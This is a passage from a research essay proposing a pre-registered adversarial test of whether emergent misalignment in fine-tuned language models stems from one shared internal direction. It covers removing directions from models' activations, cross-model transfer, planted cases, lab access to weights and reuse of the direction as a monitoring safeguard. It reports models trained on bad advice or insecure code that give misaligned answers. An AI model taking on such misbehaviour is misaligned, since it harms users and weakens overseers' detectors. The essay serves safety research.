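| Drake and Eberstadt, every layer | About 86%, if the control had no effect there either | A, but with a loss of coherence |
| Nadaf, subspace at three layers | About 37% | Inconclusive |

None of these results supports B, and changing only the layers changes the verdict on Drake and Eberstadt's model, so the layers must be chosen using other models before the test. If the effect turns out to be about half, the test will still have ruled out the strong forms of both accounts. The existing studies cannot do this because they use different models, questions and controls.

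The teams could also add a test on which the published positions clearly differ. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that two readings of a model can both be reproducible, and that only their different predictions about new conditions can show which one justifies an intervention. Here, the new condition would be using a direction taken from a model with different training data. If misalignment has one general direction, the direction from the other model should work nearly as well as the model's own.

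Li and colleagues found that directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but directions from medical advice and insecure code were not (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice, its misbehaviour increased. Drake and Eberstadt also found that a direction from code did not remove misbehaviour caused by medical advice. This test matters more than the main one to a developer who wants one detector for every kind of bad training data.

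### Proponents may not commit

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scientists who had taken part in such collaborations, only about 34 per cent reported updating their beliefs, while 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated. But the protocol only requires both sides to state in advance how probable they think each outcome is, so nobody has to change their mind.

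| Outcome | Probability according to A | Probability according to B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 0.75 | 0.05 | A by 15 to 1 |
| In between | 0.20 | 0.20 | Neither |
| Below 25% | 0.05 | 0.75 | B by 15 to 1 |

Forecasts like these invented ones would also show if the two sides no longer disagree. If B's proponents have read the published results and are unwilling to put most of their probability on the bottom row, they do not really hold B. The two sides should then find a version of the question on which they still disagree before training any models.

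Some researchers may refuse to take part. A neutral team could reconstruct their predictions from published papers, but the researchers could then reject the result, as IIT's critics were free to do with Cogitate's. Funders and journals could discourage refusal by asking for a registered prediction whenever a paper claims that an internal feature causes dangerous behaviour.

### Laboratories control access and have a stake

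The protocol works on models with public weights because anyone can edit their activations. The access that OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other in 2025 would not have been enough, since it let each lab question the other's models but not remove anything from their activations. OpenAI's own researchers, who had the weights, found its evidence for persona features in GPT-4o.

A company could run a neutral team's frozen code on its private model and return all the outputs, including those from the planted cases. The team could detect some kinds of tampering because it would know what the planted models should do. The company would still choose which model to offer and could refuse to publish. It also has a commercial interest in A, because a single direction would make monitoring and repair cheap. The result would be weaker evidence than the same result on a public model, but stronger than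 an unregistered claim by the company.

### Planted cases may not resemble natural ones

The planted directions have the same limitation as the networks built with Tracr, so the protocol uses them only to disqualify a method.

Emergent misalignment is somewhat artificial, because researchers induce it on purpose with concentrated bad data. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same harmful content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. *Emergent Mirage* found a similar sensitivity to the length of answers. The registered training data should therefore come in at least two formats, and a win in only one should count as inconclusive. In the long term, it would be better to add models that developed bad behaviour during ordinary training, such as cheating on coding tasks, though researchers cannot produce those on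 demand.

### The result may not carry to the next model

Model size and training method both seem to affect how often a model gives misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5 models on insecure code with LoRA, which adjusts a model through a small number of added weights. With the version of LoRA that needed the least compute, 10.4 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, but the rate stayed at about 2 per cent or below in the 14- and 7-billion-parameter models. When they instead updated all the weights of the largest model, misaligned answers nearly disappeared. Training on bad medical advice reversed this pattern, and about 22 per cent of answers were misaligned when they updated all the weights.

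A developer therefore could not assume that a win for A on four models applies to a fifth. But the neutral team could publish its frozen code, questions and thresholds, and developers could rerun them on each new model before relying on the direction as a safeguard. Each rerun should include a newly trained set of misaligned copies, because the direction varies between copies. Drake and Eberstadt found similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 between directions from separately trained copies of the same model, so a direction saved from an earlier model is a poor substitute for a new measurement.
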